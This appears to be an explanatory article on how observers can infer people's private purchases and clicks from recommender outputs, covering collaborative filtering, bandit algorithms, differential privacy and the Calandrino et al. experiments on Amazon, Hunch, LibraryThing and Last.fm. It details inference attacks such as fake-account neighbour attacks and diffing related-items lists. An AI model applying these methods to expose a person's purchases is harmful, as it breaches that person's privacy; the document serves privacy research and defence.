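# Inferring private preferences from what recommender systems show

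## Recommender systems and the people who can see their output

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, based on what that person and others have bought, watched, rated or clicked before. The items may be products, films, songs, news stories, posts in a social feed or advertisements. A large online shop stocks millions of products, far more than any customer could look through, so the software shows each customer only a handful.

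Companies mostly keep those records private, but they have to show people the recommendations. Because the recommendations depend on the records, someone who sees only the recommendations can sometimes infer what a particular person bought or liked. How much they can infer depends on the kind of recommender, which part of its output they can see, and what they already knew about that person.

### How records become suggestions

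*You Might Also Like*, a 2011 study by Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues of what recommendations reveal, describes the data as a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A filled cell holds a purchase, a play count or a rating. Almost all the cells are empty, and the software estimates what would go in them.

Such a table can record many kinds of behaviour. In its compliance report under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Amazon (2026) lists orders, pages viewed, searches, returns and wish lists. It also lists films watched on Prime Video and books read on Kindle, but combines these with shop data only if the customer consents. Facebook chooses suggested posts for a person's feed using the accounts and posts that person has recently followed, liked or engaged with, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Click feedback is the record of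 a user's responses to what the system showed her, such as clicks, purchases or ratings.

A recommender can work from descriptions of the items alone, without other people's data. If Ruth, an imaginary customer, reads Swedish crime novels, it can offer her more of them. Such a system is safe from the attacks Calandrino and colleagues study, because no other customer's behaviour affects what Ruth sees. But most large services use collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on patterns in many users' behaviour, so one customer's purchase can change what a stranger sees.

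**User-based collaborative filtering** finds people whose records resemble Ruth's and recommends what they liked. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Kowald, 2024) gives the standard formula, in which the predicted rating is the average of the ratings from her nearest "neighbours", weighted by how similar each one is to her. Suppose two neighbours have rated a film, one with similarity 0.9 who gave it five stars and one with similarity 0.3 who gave it one. The prediction is (0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 4 stars. If the closer neighbour had given it two stars, the prediction would have been 1.75. Real systems average over more neighbours, which reduces the effect of each, but the prediction still depends on individual people's ratings.

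**Item-based collaborative filtering** recommends products related to those a customer has already bought. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, the software looks up a list of related items for each of a visitor's recent purchases and favours items that appear on several lists. Item B is related to item A if buyers of A are more likely to buy B than the average customer is. For example, if 1% of customers buy a head torch but 20% of tent buyers do, the head torch is related to the tent. Simply counting joint purchases would lead the software to recommend Harry Potter and trash bags to everybody. Amazon's engineers found that they could refresh the lists for every product daily, even with the computers of the early 2000s. Daily updates matter for privacy because an observer can compare one day's list with the next.

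**Related-items lists** make these relationships public. Each list belongs to one item and has a heading such as "customers who bought this also bought". The page for a book about living with lupus might list a cookbook, and a visitor learns that buyers of one tend to buy the other, with no names given. Calandrino and colleagues found such lists on Netflix and YouTube, and on sites like CNN that offered no personal recommendations. Some services published much more. LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, gave the exact number of members who owned both of two titles. Amazon says that its display of products "commonly bought together" does not involve profiling. That is a fair description for the customer viewing the page, but the display is still based on other customers' purchases.

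A **bandit algorithm** picks an item, records the response, and uses it to pick the next item. For example, a news site might show two headlines for the same story to a hundred readers each, and get eight clicks on one and three on the other. From then on, most readers get the more popular headline, but the software still shows the other occasionally in case the early results were unrepresentative. Because the algorithm keeps learning while it shows headlines, one reader's click can affect what the next reader sees a moment later. When only a few people have visited, a single click may be enough to change which headline is shown.

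**Targeted ads** involve an outside party, the advertiser, who describes the people he wants to reach. On Instagram, machine-learning models then score the competing ads in an auction, with the advertiser's bid as one of the factors. The advertising annex to the same Amazon compliance report (2026) describes an audience of comedy viewers, made up of anyone who has streamed a comedy on Prime Video in the past 180 days. These people may then see matching ads in the shop. Chatbots have begun to carry targeted ads too. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes matching ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and interactions with ads, so somebody asking about recipes may see an offer for meal kits.

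### Four observers

The observer with the least access is anyone who reads public lists, which takes no account or purchases. Tech Policy Press' *Auditing Amazon Recommender Systems* describes a project in which researchers gathered the "Other customers also bought" suggestions from Amazon's French site and from the bookseller Fnac to study the platforms' effect on civic life. An attacker could collect the same pages. Inference from outputs that the observer reads but does not influence is called a passive attack, and to the company it looks like browsing. Such an attack is difficult because each update to a list combines hundreds or thousands of transactions.

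**Another customer** gets personal recommendations, which he can change by changing his own behaviour. If he feeds data into the system to learn about someone else, perhaps through fake accounts, he is carrying out an active attack. Calandrino and colleagues describe a simple one against user-based filtering. The attacker already knows some of the items in Ruth's history. If the system bases recommendations on a user's k nearest neighbours, he creates k fake accounts and gives each one exactly the items he knows. Each fake account's nearest neighbours will then very probably be the other fakes and Ruth. If the system recommends an item that none of the fakes holds, the item must have come from her. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that about eight known items are enough on a service with hundreds of thousands of users. The attack assumes that the attacker knows how the recommender works,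 and it costs money if he has to fake purchases rather than ratings.

**An advertiser** cannot see users' screens, but gets a campaign report with totals, typically of clicks and impressions. An impression is one display of an ad to one person, whether or not they click. OpenAI likewise promises that advertisers receive only aggregate figures and never see chats or personal details. Totals protect people well when the audience is large, but the advertiser helps choose the audience. If the advertiser's description fits only one person, the total is about that person, a weakness researchers have tested on Facebook. It is also not hard to become an advertiser. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-serve tool for setting up campaigns. The company says its plans include guardrails against narrow targeting.

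**An onlooker** sees the target's own screen or ads. He may be her husband, a colleague watching while she shares her screen, or a friend who has borrowed her laptop. He knows whose screen it is, so he needs no statistics to connect the output with a person. He may also see past output. For example, ChatGPT's settings include a history of the ads an account has received, with brand names and times. Anyone holding her unlocked phone can read this history unless she has cleared it, whereas the advertiser gets only a total.

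### Two routes by which data leaks

Recommendations can reveal a person's private data to anyone else who sees them. *Privacy in Recommender Systems*, by Jeckmans, Beye and colleagues, gives the example of a wife who buys her husband a present and wants to keep it secret. If they share an account, he may receive recommendations based on the purchase. The software is working as intended, but a second person can see its output. Separate accounts would help, although Jeckmans and colleagues point out that some services do not allow them and that advertising cookies are stored in a browser the whole household may use.

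An advertiser's report also belongs with this route, though less obviously. It counts what people in the audience saw, so if Ruth is the only person in the audience, someone reading the report can learn about the ads she saw without being near her screen.

Ruth's data can also change what other people are shown. When she buys a book, the system uses the purchase to calculate related-items lists and strangers' recommendations, usually without her or the strangers noticing. People who read the public lists or pose as customers rely on this effect. Making Ruth's account private does not prevent the leak, because the information gets out through what other people are shown, not through her account.

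The effect is larger when fewer other people have bought the same item. One more sale of a book with four other buyers may visibly reorder its list, while one more sale of a bestseller makes little difference among thousands. Jeckmans and colleagues cite earlier work on people with eccentric tastes, who are at higher risk than average users because the recommendations that draw on their ratings draw on few other people's. They also note that each recommendation reveals very little, and that it was unclear how much a large number of them would reveal together.

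### What the observer already knows

A change in a public list doesn't identify the person who caused it. To connect it with Ruth, the observer needs auxiliary information, meaning what he knows about her before he looks at the recommendations. Suppose he knows four rather obscure books that she owns, and one week a guide to personal bankruptcy climbs in the lists for all four. Four unrelated buyers could have caused that, but a single buyer who owns all four books is the simpler explanation, and he knows that Ruth owns them. Well-known books would be less useful to him because their lists change with general fashion. Calandrino and colleagues used this reasoning in their experiments on Amazon and other sites.

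Auxiliary information about what a person buys or reads is often easy to get. People review products under their own names, and Amazon may mark the review as a verified purchase. They list favourite books on social networks. When Calandrino and colleagues wrote, a Kindle owner could tweet a passage from a book and the tweet would identify the book automatically. People also tell friends and colleagues what they are reading. For these reasons, Calandrino and colleagues do not consider the need for auxiliary information much of an obstacle, and they count an attack as successful only if it reveals something the attacker did not already know.

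That seems right for people who leave a long public trail, but less so for those who leave none. It also suggests that an acquaintance is often better placed than a distant stranger. How much an observer needs to know also varies. An onlooker only needs to know whose screen he is looking at, while an advertiser needs enough facts about Ruth to write a description that fits only her.

### Prediction and inference

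Prediction is easy to confuse with inference about what someone did, because both use statistics and end in a statement about a person. An example of prediction is guessing that Ruth probably likes gardening books because people of her age who buy similar things tend to like them. Working out that she bought a particular gardening book last week is inference about what she did.

One way to distinguish prediction from inference is to imagine deleting the target from the database. The prediction would hardly change, because it rests on what other people do, but the inference would fail, because the trace it relied on would be gone. Calandrino and colleagues make the same point about their method, which works better when nobody in the database resembles the target and does not work at all when the target is absent.

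They also ran a direct comparison on Hunch, a website that asked users multiple-choice questions about themselves and published statistics on how the answers correlated. The task was to find ten unknown answers for each of eight simulated users, given thirty known ones. A predictor that used the published statistics in the ordinary way got 27 of the 80 answers right (33.75%). An algorithm that watched how the statistics changed after the users had answered got 59 right (73.75%). The simulated users drew their answers at random in line with each answer's overall popularity, so the known answers probably held few clues to the others. Real people are more consistent, and a predictor should do better on them. Still, the design makes it clear that the algorithm's success came from tracking changes in the statistics, since there was so little resemblance between people for it to exploit.

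Inference is a clearer breach of privacy than prediction. Jeckmans and colleagues say that a breach occurs when information moves outside its intended scope, for instance by reaching someone it was not meant for. Ruth revealed her purchase to the shop by making it, but she did not tell her neighbour. If he infers the purchase from the shop's lists, he has learned a fact from her record. He learns nothing from her record if he only predicts the purchase from her age and other interests, since he could have made the same guess if she had never used the shop.

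Predictions can still do harm. Calandrino and colleagues observe that being able to deny a doubtful inference is little help against an insurer who judges by risk or an employer who judges by prejudice. The same is true of a prediction. Ads can be based on either predictions or recorded behavior. Amazon's group of comedy viewers consists of devices that have streamed a comedy, while a model selects its group of probable luxury-car owners by finding customers whose purchases and browsing resemble those of known owners. Someone who notices an ad for car wax on Ruth's screen usually cannot tell whether it was chosen because of something she did, a model's prediction about her, or the page she was reading.

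### Stolen and re-identified records

Someone who breaks into a company's database, buys its records or looks through them as an employee has the data itself and does not need to infer anything. Re-identification, which means attaching names to anonymous records, is also a different problem. Netflix once published film ratings with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations, and the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of them to public reviews on the film site IMDb by looking for similar ratings given at around the same time. An observer of recommendations usually knows whose preferences he wants to infer but does not have that person's records. He can still work from the recommendations even if the company guards its database perfectly and never publishes a dataset.

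## Why keeping clicks secret is not enough

A bandit algorithm learns from each click, so if one user had clicked differently, it might have shown later users different items. As Azize and Basu point out in *When Privacy Meets Partial Information* (2022), those items therefore reveal something about the first user's preference even if the company keeps her click secret.

The same argument applies to responses more sensitive than a click on a headline. *Concentrated Differential Privacy for Bandits* (2023) gives the example of a bandit algorithm that recommends one of several medicines to a new patient each day, then records whether the medicine cured her. The algorithm shifts towards the medicines that work, so its recommendations hold clues to how earlier patients fared, even if nobody releases the results.

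### An example with three users

Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same story, A and B. It shows A to user 1 and B to user 2. User 3 gets the headline with the higher click rate, or A if there is a tie. An observer knows this rule and sees all three headlines, but he sees neither click. There are four possibilities:

| Did user 1 click A? | Did user 2 click B? | Headline for user 3 |
|---|---|---|
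| No | No | A |
| No | Yes | B |
| Yes | No | A |
| Yes | Yes | A |

If user 3 gets B, only the second row fits, so the observer knows that user 1 did not click and user 2 did. If user 3 gets A, three rows remain, and the chance that user 2 clicked falls from 1/2 to 1/3, assuming all four rows were equally likely at the start.

If the site instead shows the leading headline with probability 0.75 and the other one with probability 0.25, user 3 can get B whatever the first two users did. The chance of B is 0.75 in the second row and 0.25 in each of the others, for a total of 1.5. The two rows in which user 2 clicked contribute 1.0 of that total. Seeing B therefore raises the chance that user 2 clicked from 1/2 to 1.0/1.5, or 2/3. In the earlier case, seeing B made it certain that user 2 had clicked.

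An observer who already knows some of the clicks can learn more about the others. Suppose he is user 1 and deliberately did not click, which makes this a small active attack. Only the first two rows remain possible, and seeing B now raises the chance that user 2 clicked to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25), or 3/4. This one headline cannot raise the chance any further, because changing a single click never changes the probability of either headline by more than a factor of three. Statisticians call this factor a likelihood ratio. Its natural logarithm, ln 3 or about 1.10, is the example's epsilon (ε), the number that limits how much one record may change the probabilities. To provide this protection, the site shows the less popular headline a quarter of the time.

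A single click usually matters less in a busy system than in the three-user example. Wang, Zhao and Wang (2022), in *Dynamic Global Sensitivity for Differentially Private Contextual Bandits*, calculate that in a common type of bandit algorithm the largest effect one click can have on the system's estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds so far. A test in *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Contextual Bandits* (2019) is consistent with this. It used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the data used to build a system. The attacker's rate of correct "yes" answers exceeded the rate of false ones by 1–2 percentage points early in training and by less than 0.75 points later. However, the test used images of handwritten digits, and an average can hide a few records whose presence is easy to infer. Even in a large system, one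 click can matter as much as in the three-user example if the item is new or the user is unusual.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Let D be the data, D′ the same data with one record changed, and M an algorithm that makes some random choices. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

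Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, changing one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a click, the output can raise that to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.3% when ε is 5.

A positive δ allows a small exception. A system that published every click with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so designers need to keep δ tiny. Wang and colleagues need a positive δ because their limit on the effect of a click holds only with high probability.

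For a bandit recommender, the data are the clicks and the output is the whole sequence of items. Azize and Basu require that π(a | r) ≤ e^ε × π(a | r′), where π(a | r) is the probability that the system shows the sequence of items a when the users' responses are r. This must hold for every a and for every two sequences of responses, r and r′, that differ at exactly one step.

The limit has to cover the whole sequence. The example stopped after one random choice, but if the site carried on in the same way, user 2's click could also affect the headline for user 4. Two random choices could then change the odds by a factor of up to 3 × 3 = 9. After ten later users, the factor could reach 3^10, or about 59,000, which is hardly any protection. A private bandit algorithm has to keep the combined factor small over thousands of users, and this usually reduces the number of clicks it gets.

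*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains that the guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows, because it is a property of the algorithm. Somebody who knows four obscure books that Ruth owns may begin with a strong suspicion about a fifth, but the system's output can change the odds by at most a factor of e^ε for each record that the definition protects.

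It also doesn't matter whether the observer influences the system. *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this situation as a game in which the adversary supplies all the responses. At each step he prepares two possible responses based on the items he has seen. The system receives the first response at every step except possibly one chosen step, where it may receive the second. The adversary then has to work out from the items alone which response the system received at that step. An attacker who controls every account except for one click is in the same position.

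Differential privacy limits inference but does not prevent prediction. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premium. The study would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so by their definition it leaked nothing about him.

### Why the system has to make random choices

A deterministic learner always shows the same items when it receives the same responses. Suppose changing one click would change the sequence of items from a to b. The probability of a is then 1 with the original click and 0 with the changed one. The definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which holds only if δ is at least 1, and a δ of 1 permits anything. A deterministic system can therefore satisfy the definition with a smaller δ only if changing a single click never changes what it shows. But then changing several clicks has no effect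 either, since they can be changed one at a time, so the system is not learning.

Some widely used bandit algorithms are deterministic, apart from breaking ties. One, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), always shows the item with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the item's average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. Others make random choices to explore. *Achieving Privacy in the Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2017) uses the privacy that one such algorithm, EXP3, already provides. But random choices don't guarantee a useful ε. If the system shows the leading item with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.001, the likelihood ratio is 999 and ε is about 6.9.

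Once an output is differentially private, later processing cannot undo the protection. Suppose someone applies a calculation g to the output of M. The result falls in a set S exactly when M's output falls in the set of outputs that g sends to S. The definition already limits the probability of that set, so the same ε and δ apply to the result. An attacker therefore cannot get past these limits with a faster computer or a better statistical model. Wang and colleagues explain that a designer can add noise to the collected clicks or to the estimates based on them, and the items the system then selects have the same guarantee. The guarantee no longer applies if a later step uses the original clicks.

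### One click or all of a user's clicks

In Azize and Basu's definition, the two sequences of responses differ at a single step. The guarantee covers all of a user's responses if she visits only once, as each patient does in the medicine example. But Ruth may click on hundreds of items in a year. If the guarantee for each click is ε, changing k of her clicks can multiply the probability of an output by as much as e^(kε). With ε at 0.1, one changed click can alter that probability by at most about 11%, but fifty can multiply it by as much as e^5, or about 148.

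An observer might then be unsure whether Ruth clicked on any particular article about bankruptcy but still be confident that she reads a lot of them. To rule this out, D and D′ have to differ in everything Ruth did, not just in one click. This stronger guarantee requires more noise for the same ε. A company that announces an ε therefore hasn't fully specified its guarantee unless it also says what counts as one record.

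Azize and Basu's definition also protects only the responses. Many recommenders choose an item using a **context**, information such as the user's age, her past purchases or the descriptions of the available items. Protecting the clicks does not hide the context, even when the context reveals as much as the clicks do.

### The local and joint versions

The definition so far assumes that people trust the company, which collects the true clicks and adds randomness before showing anything. Azize and Basu call this global differential privacy. **Local differential privacy** removes the need for this trust by randomising each user's data before the company receives it.

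*Lowering the cost of anonymization* illustrates the idea with a survey on whether people follow social-distancing rules. Each person answers truthfully with probability 50% and otherwise gives a random yes or no. The recorded answer is then true with probability 75% and false with probability 25%, so the ratio is three and ε is ln 3, as in the headline example. Ruth's browser could randomize her clicks in the same way. Neither the company nor an employee or hacker who looked through its database would then have a reliable record of any one click. The later recommendations would also be safe, because they would be based only on the noisy reports. Even the deterministic rule for choosing headlines would satisfy the definition, with an ε of ln 3 for each click, no matter how many users followed.

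Randomising clicks makes the signal much weaker. Suppose that 8% of readers click on one headline and 3% on the other. After randomisation, the reported rates are 29% and 26.5%. The gap has halved and there is far more random variation around it, so the site needs about sixteen times as many readers to tell the headlines apart equally well. Azize and Basu also conclude that the local version gives stronger privacy but makes the system lose more rewards.

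**Joint differential privacy** leaves out the recommendations Ruth herself sees, so they can still depend on her data. If the definition covered them and protected all her data, she would get much the same suggestions as everybody else. The joint version requires that when her data changes, the probability of any combination of items shown to all the other users changes by no more than the factor e^ε, plus δ. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier researchers adopted it for a bandit algorithm that protected contexts as well as clicks.

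Joint differential privacy guards against other customers and, if the definition also covers the public lists, against people who read those lists. An attacker gains nothing by pooling many fake accounts, because the guarantee covers everything the other accounts see together. Joint differential privacy does not guard against an onlooker who sees Ruth's own recommendations, because the definition leaves those out. It also does not cover an advertiser's report on the ads she saw, unless the company adds noise to that report too. Local differential privacy limits what all of these observers, and the company itself, can learn from her randomised data.

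### Estimating tastes from the choices alone

These definitions limit the worst case. Researchers who study the "inverse bandit" problem ask how much an observer can learn from an ordinary bandit algorithm without such protection. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced the problem, which is to estimate each item's average reward from the algorithm's sequence of choices, without seeing any rewards.

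Their method is easiest to follow for an algorithm called successive elimination. The system shows all the items in turn and drops an item once its average reward trails the leader's by a set threshold, which shrinks as evidence builds up. Because the system drops the item as soon as the gap reaches the threshold, the moment it disappears reveals the size of the gap. In the standard version, an item dropped after n showings in a run of T rounds trails the best item by about 2√(2 ln T / n). With 10,000 rounds, an item that disappears after 400 showings is about 43 percentage points behind, and one that disappears after 1,600 is about 21 points behind.

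Guo and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and they obtain the same result for UCB. An observer who could see all the secret rewards and average them would do only slightly better, so hiding the rewards hardly slows the observer down for these two algorithms. A good recommender does limit what the observer can learn, because it soon stops showing unpopular items and n stays small, but the observer can learn more if the system explores more.

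The result depends on the observer knowing which algorithm the system uses, its settings and the average reward of the best item. Without the settings, he can still work out, for example, that one item is twice as far behind the best as another, but not how far behind either is. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the choices reveal almost nothing. The system shows items at random for a fixed period and then always shows the winner, so the observer learns which item won but not by how much. They tested their estimators on simulated data and on problems such as choosing how to charge a battery, not on a recommender with real users.

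An item's average reward reflects Ruth's private preferences only if she is the user in every round. If every round involves a different user, the average measures the item's popularity in the population.

Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, simulated this case. They took film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and music ratings from Amazon Reviews, and summarised each item and each user's taste as a short list of numbers. A simulated recommender then learned one user's taste by suggesting items, while an observer tried to estimate the same taste from the suggestions. An error of 0 is perfect, and an observer who set every number to zero would have an error of 1. The results are averages over ten users:

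| Numbers describing a taste | MovieLens: observer | MovieLens: recommender | Amazon Reviews: observer | Amazon Reviews: recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The observer learned something about each user. With the most detailed description of musical taste, he even did better than the recommender, which had seen the ratings. But a general picture of a user's taste does not show that she liked a particular album. The observer also had a lot of help, since he knew the algorithm, the best item and its reward, and which items remained candidates at each stage. The related tests with artificial items ran for thousands to hundreds of thousands of suggestions, far more than most people will ever respond to.

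Two papers from 2026 describe methods that require less knowledge of the algorithm. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) assume that the observer sees the descriptions of the available items and which one the system chooses. The observer discards the early rounds, when the system is still experimenting, and looks for a rule that reproduces the later choices. Guo and colleagues need those early rounds because their system shows the same item for ever once it has settled. In Kong and colleagues' setting, the available items keep changing, so even a settled system's choices keep revealing which features it favours. Kong and colleagues prove that the observer's rule improves at the same rate as the system's own, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with 200 items and 10,000 rounds, the observer's estimate was about as accurate as the system's if the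 observer discarded the right number of rounds. The observer recovers a single set of weights that applies to all the rounds. If many users share the system, these weights describe their common taste rather than any one person's clicks.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies algorithms that choose items at random but favour those that seem better. The observer can work without knowing the exact algorithm, as long as it behaves like one he can analyse, but he must estimate the probability of each choice. If the system updates only occasionally, he can do this by counting how often each item appears between updates. In the simulations, he had 500 to 2,000 choices to count between updates. The method fails once the system chooses one item almost every time, because very different estimates of the other items then produce almost identical behaviour. The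 paper notes that the results could reveal users' sensitive preferences, and it leaves the connection with differential privacy as an open question.

All four papers assume that the observer sees every choice the system makes, but few real observers do. An onlooker comes closest, but he would have to watch one person's screen for a very long time. The theory proves that secret clicks can leak, and in some cases how quickly, but it cannot be used to estimate how much leaks from a commercial service to somebody who sees only some of its choices.

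### A claim about Amazon and Facebook

Wang and colleagues also write that there have been reports of real privacy breaches in Amazon's recommendations and Facebook's advertising, in which an adversary could learn a good deal about a user "solely based on the system's recommendation sequence". If "solely" is accurate, the observer in those cases knew nothing about the user beforehand, put nothing into the system, and saw only the items it showed. There is already some reason to doubt this, because Calandrino and colleagues' method starts from items the attacker knows the target has bought, and an advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and reads a report. The experiments on the two companies' systems are the proper test of the claim.

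## Experiments on public related-items lists: Amazon, Hunch, LibraryThing and Last.fm

In 2011, Calandrino and colleagues ran experiments on Amazon, Hunch, LibraryThing and the music service Last.fm. They could check their inferences on every site except Amazon, because users of the other three had either made their records public or agreed to take part. The Amazon results are therefore much harder to interpret.

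### How the attack works

The observer saves the related-items list for each item he knows Ruth has, saves it again after the site updates, and notes which items have entered the list or moved up. If the same item gains ground in enough of the lists at once, he infers that Ruth has just acquired it. In the example of the bankruptcy guide, the lists for her four books might change like this from one day to the next:

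| Ruth's book | Bankruptcy guide | New thriller | Atlas of canals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field guide to mosses | Up 4 places | Up 1 place | No change |
| History of canals | Up 2 places | No change | Up 3 places |
| Finnish grammar | Enters the list | Down 1 place | No change |
| Memoir about lupus | Up 3 places | No change | No change |
| **Lists in which it gained** | **4** | **1** | **1** |

The simplest score is the count in the bottom row. With a threshold of three, the observer infers that Ruth bought the bankruptcy guide and ignores the other two books. He also learns roughly when she bought it, because he knows the dates of the two sets of lists.

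Simply counting the lists in which an item rises can mislead when the known items have nearly the same audience. In an example from Calandrino and colleagues, a film rises in the lists for both the first and second seasons of *The Office*. Most people who watched one season also watched the other, so the second list adds hardly any evidence. The scoring therefore has to suit each site, and it gives more weight to lists for obscure items or for items from different genres.

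### Why unusual tastes are easier to detect

Amazon's original published method compared items by cosine similarity. For purchases, this is the number of customers who bought both items, divided by the square root of the product of their separate numbers of buyers. Suppose two books have ten buyers each, and two people bought both. The similarity is 2/10, or 0.2. If Ruth already bought the first book and now buys the second, it rises to 3/√(10 × 11), or about 0.29. If she had instead bought one of two bestsellers with 10,000 buyers each and 2,000 in common, buying the other would raise their similarity only from 0.2 to about 0.20009.

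The first change could easily move a book several places, but the second would almost certainly be invisible. Obscure items also tend to appear near the bottom of related-items lists, where the order is less stable and a single purchase has the most effect.

Unusual combinations matter because they leave fewer people who could have caused the change. If three books are each owned by one customer in a thousand, and owning one has nothing to do with owning another, about one customer in a billion owns all three. If the books are volumes of the same series, it might be one in two thousand. The attack can work even if other customers own every item the observer knows Ruth owns, but any of them could also have caused the change he sees.

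### Yield and accuracy

Calandrino and colleagues measure an attack by its yield and accuracy. **Yield** is the number of inferences, right or wrong, that the algorithm makes per user in each observation period. **Accuracy** is the percentage of those inferences that are correct. In the example above, a threshold of three gives a yield of one. Lowering the threshold to one raises the yield to three, but if Ruth bought only the bankruptcy guide, accuracy falls from 100% to 33%.

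Yield counts wrong inferences as well as right ones because an attacker can decide how many inferences to make but not how many will be right. Accuracy ignores purchases the algorithm misses, so an attack can be 90% accurate and still find only a small part of what somebody bought. That small part may be enough if it includes a purchase that reveals an illness.

A real attacker would not know his accuracy either. He could estimate it by testing the attack on people whose records are public, but the estimate might not hold for a target who buys less or has more ordinary tastes.

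The four experiments differed a good deal in what the attacker could see and what he already knew:

| Site | What the attacker read | People tested | Known items per person | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch | Exact statistics on pairs of answers | 5 volunteers, then 8 simulated users | 15 answers, then 30 | An update cycle of about 2–3 weeks |
| LibraryThing | Two lists of 10–30 books for each book, updated daily | 3 | 200 books | 4 months |
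| Last.fm | Lists of up to 250 tracks, with similarity scores | 9 | 500 tracks | 6 months, with one update |
| Amazon | The top 10 related items, and sales ranks | 539 active reviewers by the end | About 120 reviewed items | 1 month |

### Hunch

Hunch gave the attacker the most exact data. Its API, which lets software request data automatically, supplied the covariance between every pair of answers to its questions. Covariance here is the share of users who gave both answers, minus the share expected if the answers were unrelated.

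Suppose 100 of 1,000 users say they are left-handed, 50 say they distrust doctors, and five say both. The covariance is 0.005 − (0.1 × 0.05), which is zero. If Ruth, one of the left-handed users, now says she distrusts doctors too, the covariance rises to 0.006 − (0.1 × 0.051), or 0.0009. If a right-handed user says it instead, the covariance falls by 0.0001. An observer who sees a rise therefore knows that a left-handed user gave the answer, provided nobody else answered in the meantime. Nine right-handed users giving the same answer would cancel the effect of Ruth's, which is one reason the attack works better on questions that few people are answering.

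The task was harder because Hunch updated its statistics in batches. Its roughly 5,000 possible answers formed 12.5 million pairs, and one pair might change on Tuesday and another on Thursday. The algorithm first checked which of Ruth's known answers had entered the statistics by looking for increases in their covariances with each other. It then looked for an unknown answer whose covariances with most of those answers had also risen. If ten of her fifteen known answers had entered the statistics, and the covariances between "distrusts doctors" and seven of those ten had risen, that answer had a support of seven and a score of 70%. The algorithm accepted an answer only if both numbers were high enough.

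Calandrino and colleagues call the attack passive, but the attacker chooses a list of questions and sends the target links to them, and the method assumes that the target answers them all at the same time. The researchers did not study how the attacker would persuade the target to do this. By deciding what the target answers and when, the attacker influences the system through the target. The Hunch results therefore don't show how well an attacker would do by only reading the statistics and waiting.

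The algorithm got 73.75% of the answers right, against 33.75% for a Bayesian predictor. For each possible answer, the predictor multiplied together that answer's probabilities given each of the known answers, then picked the answer with the highest product. Eighty answers is a small sample, but a difference of 32 correct answers is too large to be luck. With different settings the algorithm reached 78%, still without skipping a question. It made fewer mistakes as the number of known answers increased from 10 to 30.

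At its strictest, the algorithm inferred a third of the test users' secret answers without error, but the small samples make this result less conclusive. A third of the 80 simulated answers is about 27, and an algorithm that was wrong 10% of the time would get 27 in a row right about once in 17 attempts. The five volunteers had only 25 secret answers between them. A third of those is about eight, and an algorithm with that error rate would get eight in a row right more than 40% of the time. Calandrino and colleagues also chose how to set the two thresholds based on what worked well across these experiments, so the results might be somewhat worse for new users.

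Nobody can repeat the test on Hunch, which removed the covariances from its API and was later bought by eBay. Calandrino and colleagues say the removal was unrelated to their research.

### LibraryThing and Last.fm

Most sites publish lists rather than exact statistics, and LibraryThing was a fairly favourable site for making inferences from such lists. It had over a million members, and each book had one list of common related books and another of obscure ones. Calandrino and colleagues picked three members who were adding 30 to 40 books a month and treated 200 random books from each person's catalogue as known. The algorithm counted only the lists for less popular known books.

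With a loose threshold, the attack made 58 inferences per user, of which 50% (about 29) were correct. With a strict threshold, it made six, of which 90% (five or six) were correct. If the totals cover all four months, in which each member would have added roughly 120 to 160 books, the attack found around a fifth of the new books with the loose threshold and about 4% with the strict one.

Many of the mistakes came from public libraries. A library may catalogue thousands of books on LibraryThing, including every one that the attacker uses to recognise his target. A new book rarely rose in more than 20 of the related-items lists for the target's books at once, and 20 books were not always enough to tell a private reader from a library that owned all of them. In those cases, the algorithm wrongly attributed the library's new book to the reader.

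These mistakes also suggest that the attack would be less accurate for ordinary members, who add fewer books. Other people's activity causes false inferences whether or not the target adds anything. If Ruth added a tenth as many books as the three members in the test, and all else stayed the same, the loose threshold would produce about three correct inferences and the same 29 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 9%. She could still be exposed if one of her books caused an unusually clear change, but the attacker would face many more false leads for each correct inference.

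Last.fm was a harder target. It had more than 30 million monthly users and normally updated all its lists together once a month, so any one listener's effect was mixed with that of millions of others. It tended not to publish lists for unpopular tracks, which would have been the most revealing, and it allowed no more than two tracks by the same artist in a list. The experiment also coincided with a change to Last.fm's recommender. In six months the researchers saw only one update, which came after about four months and may have included changes unrelated to what people had played.

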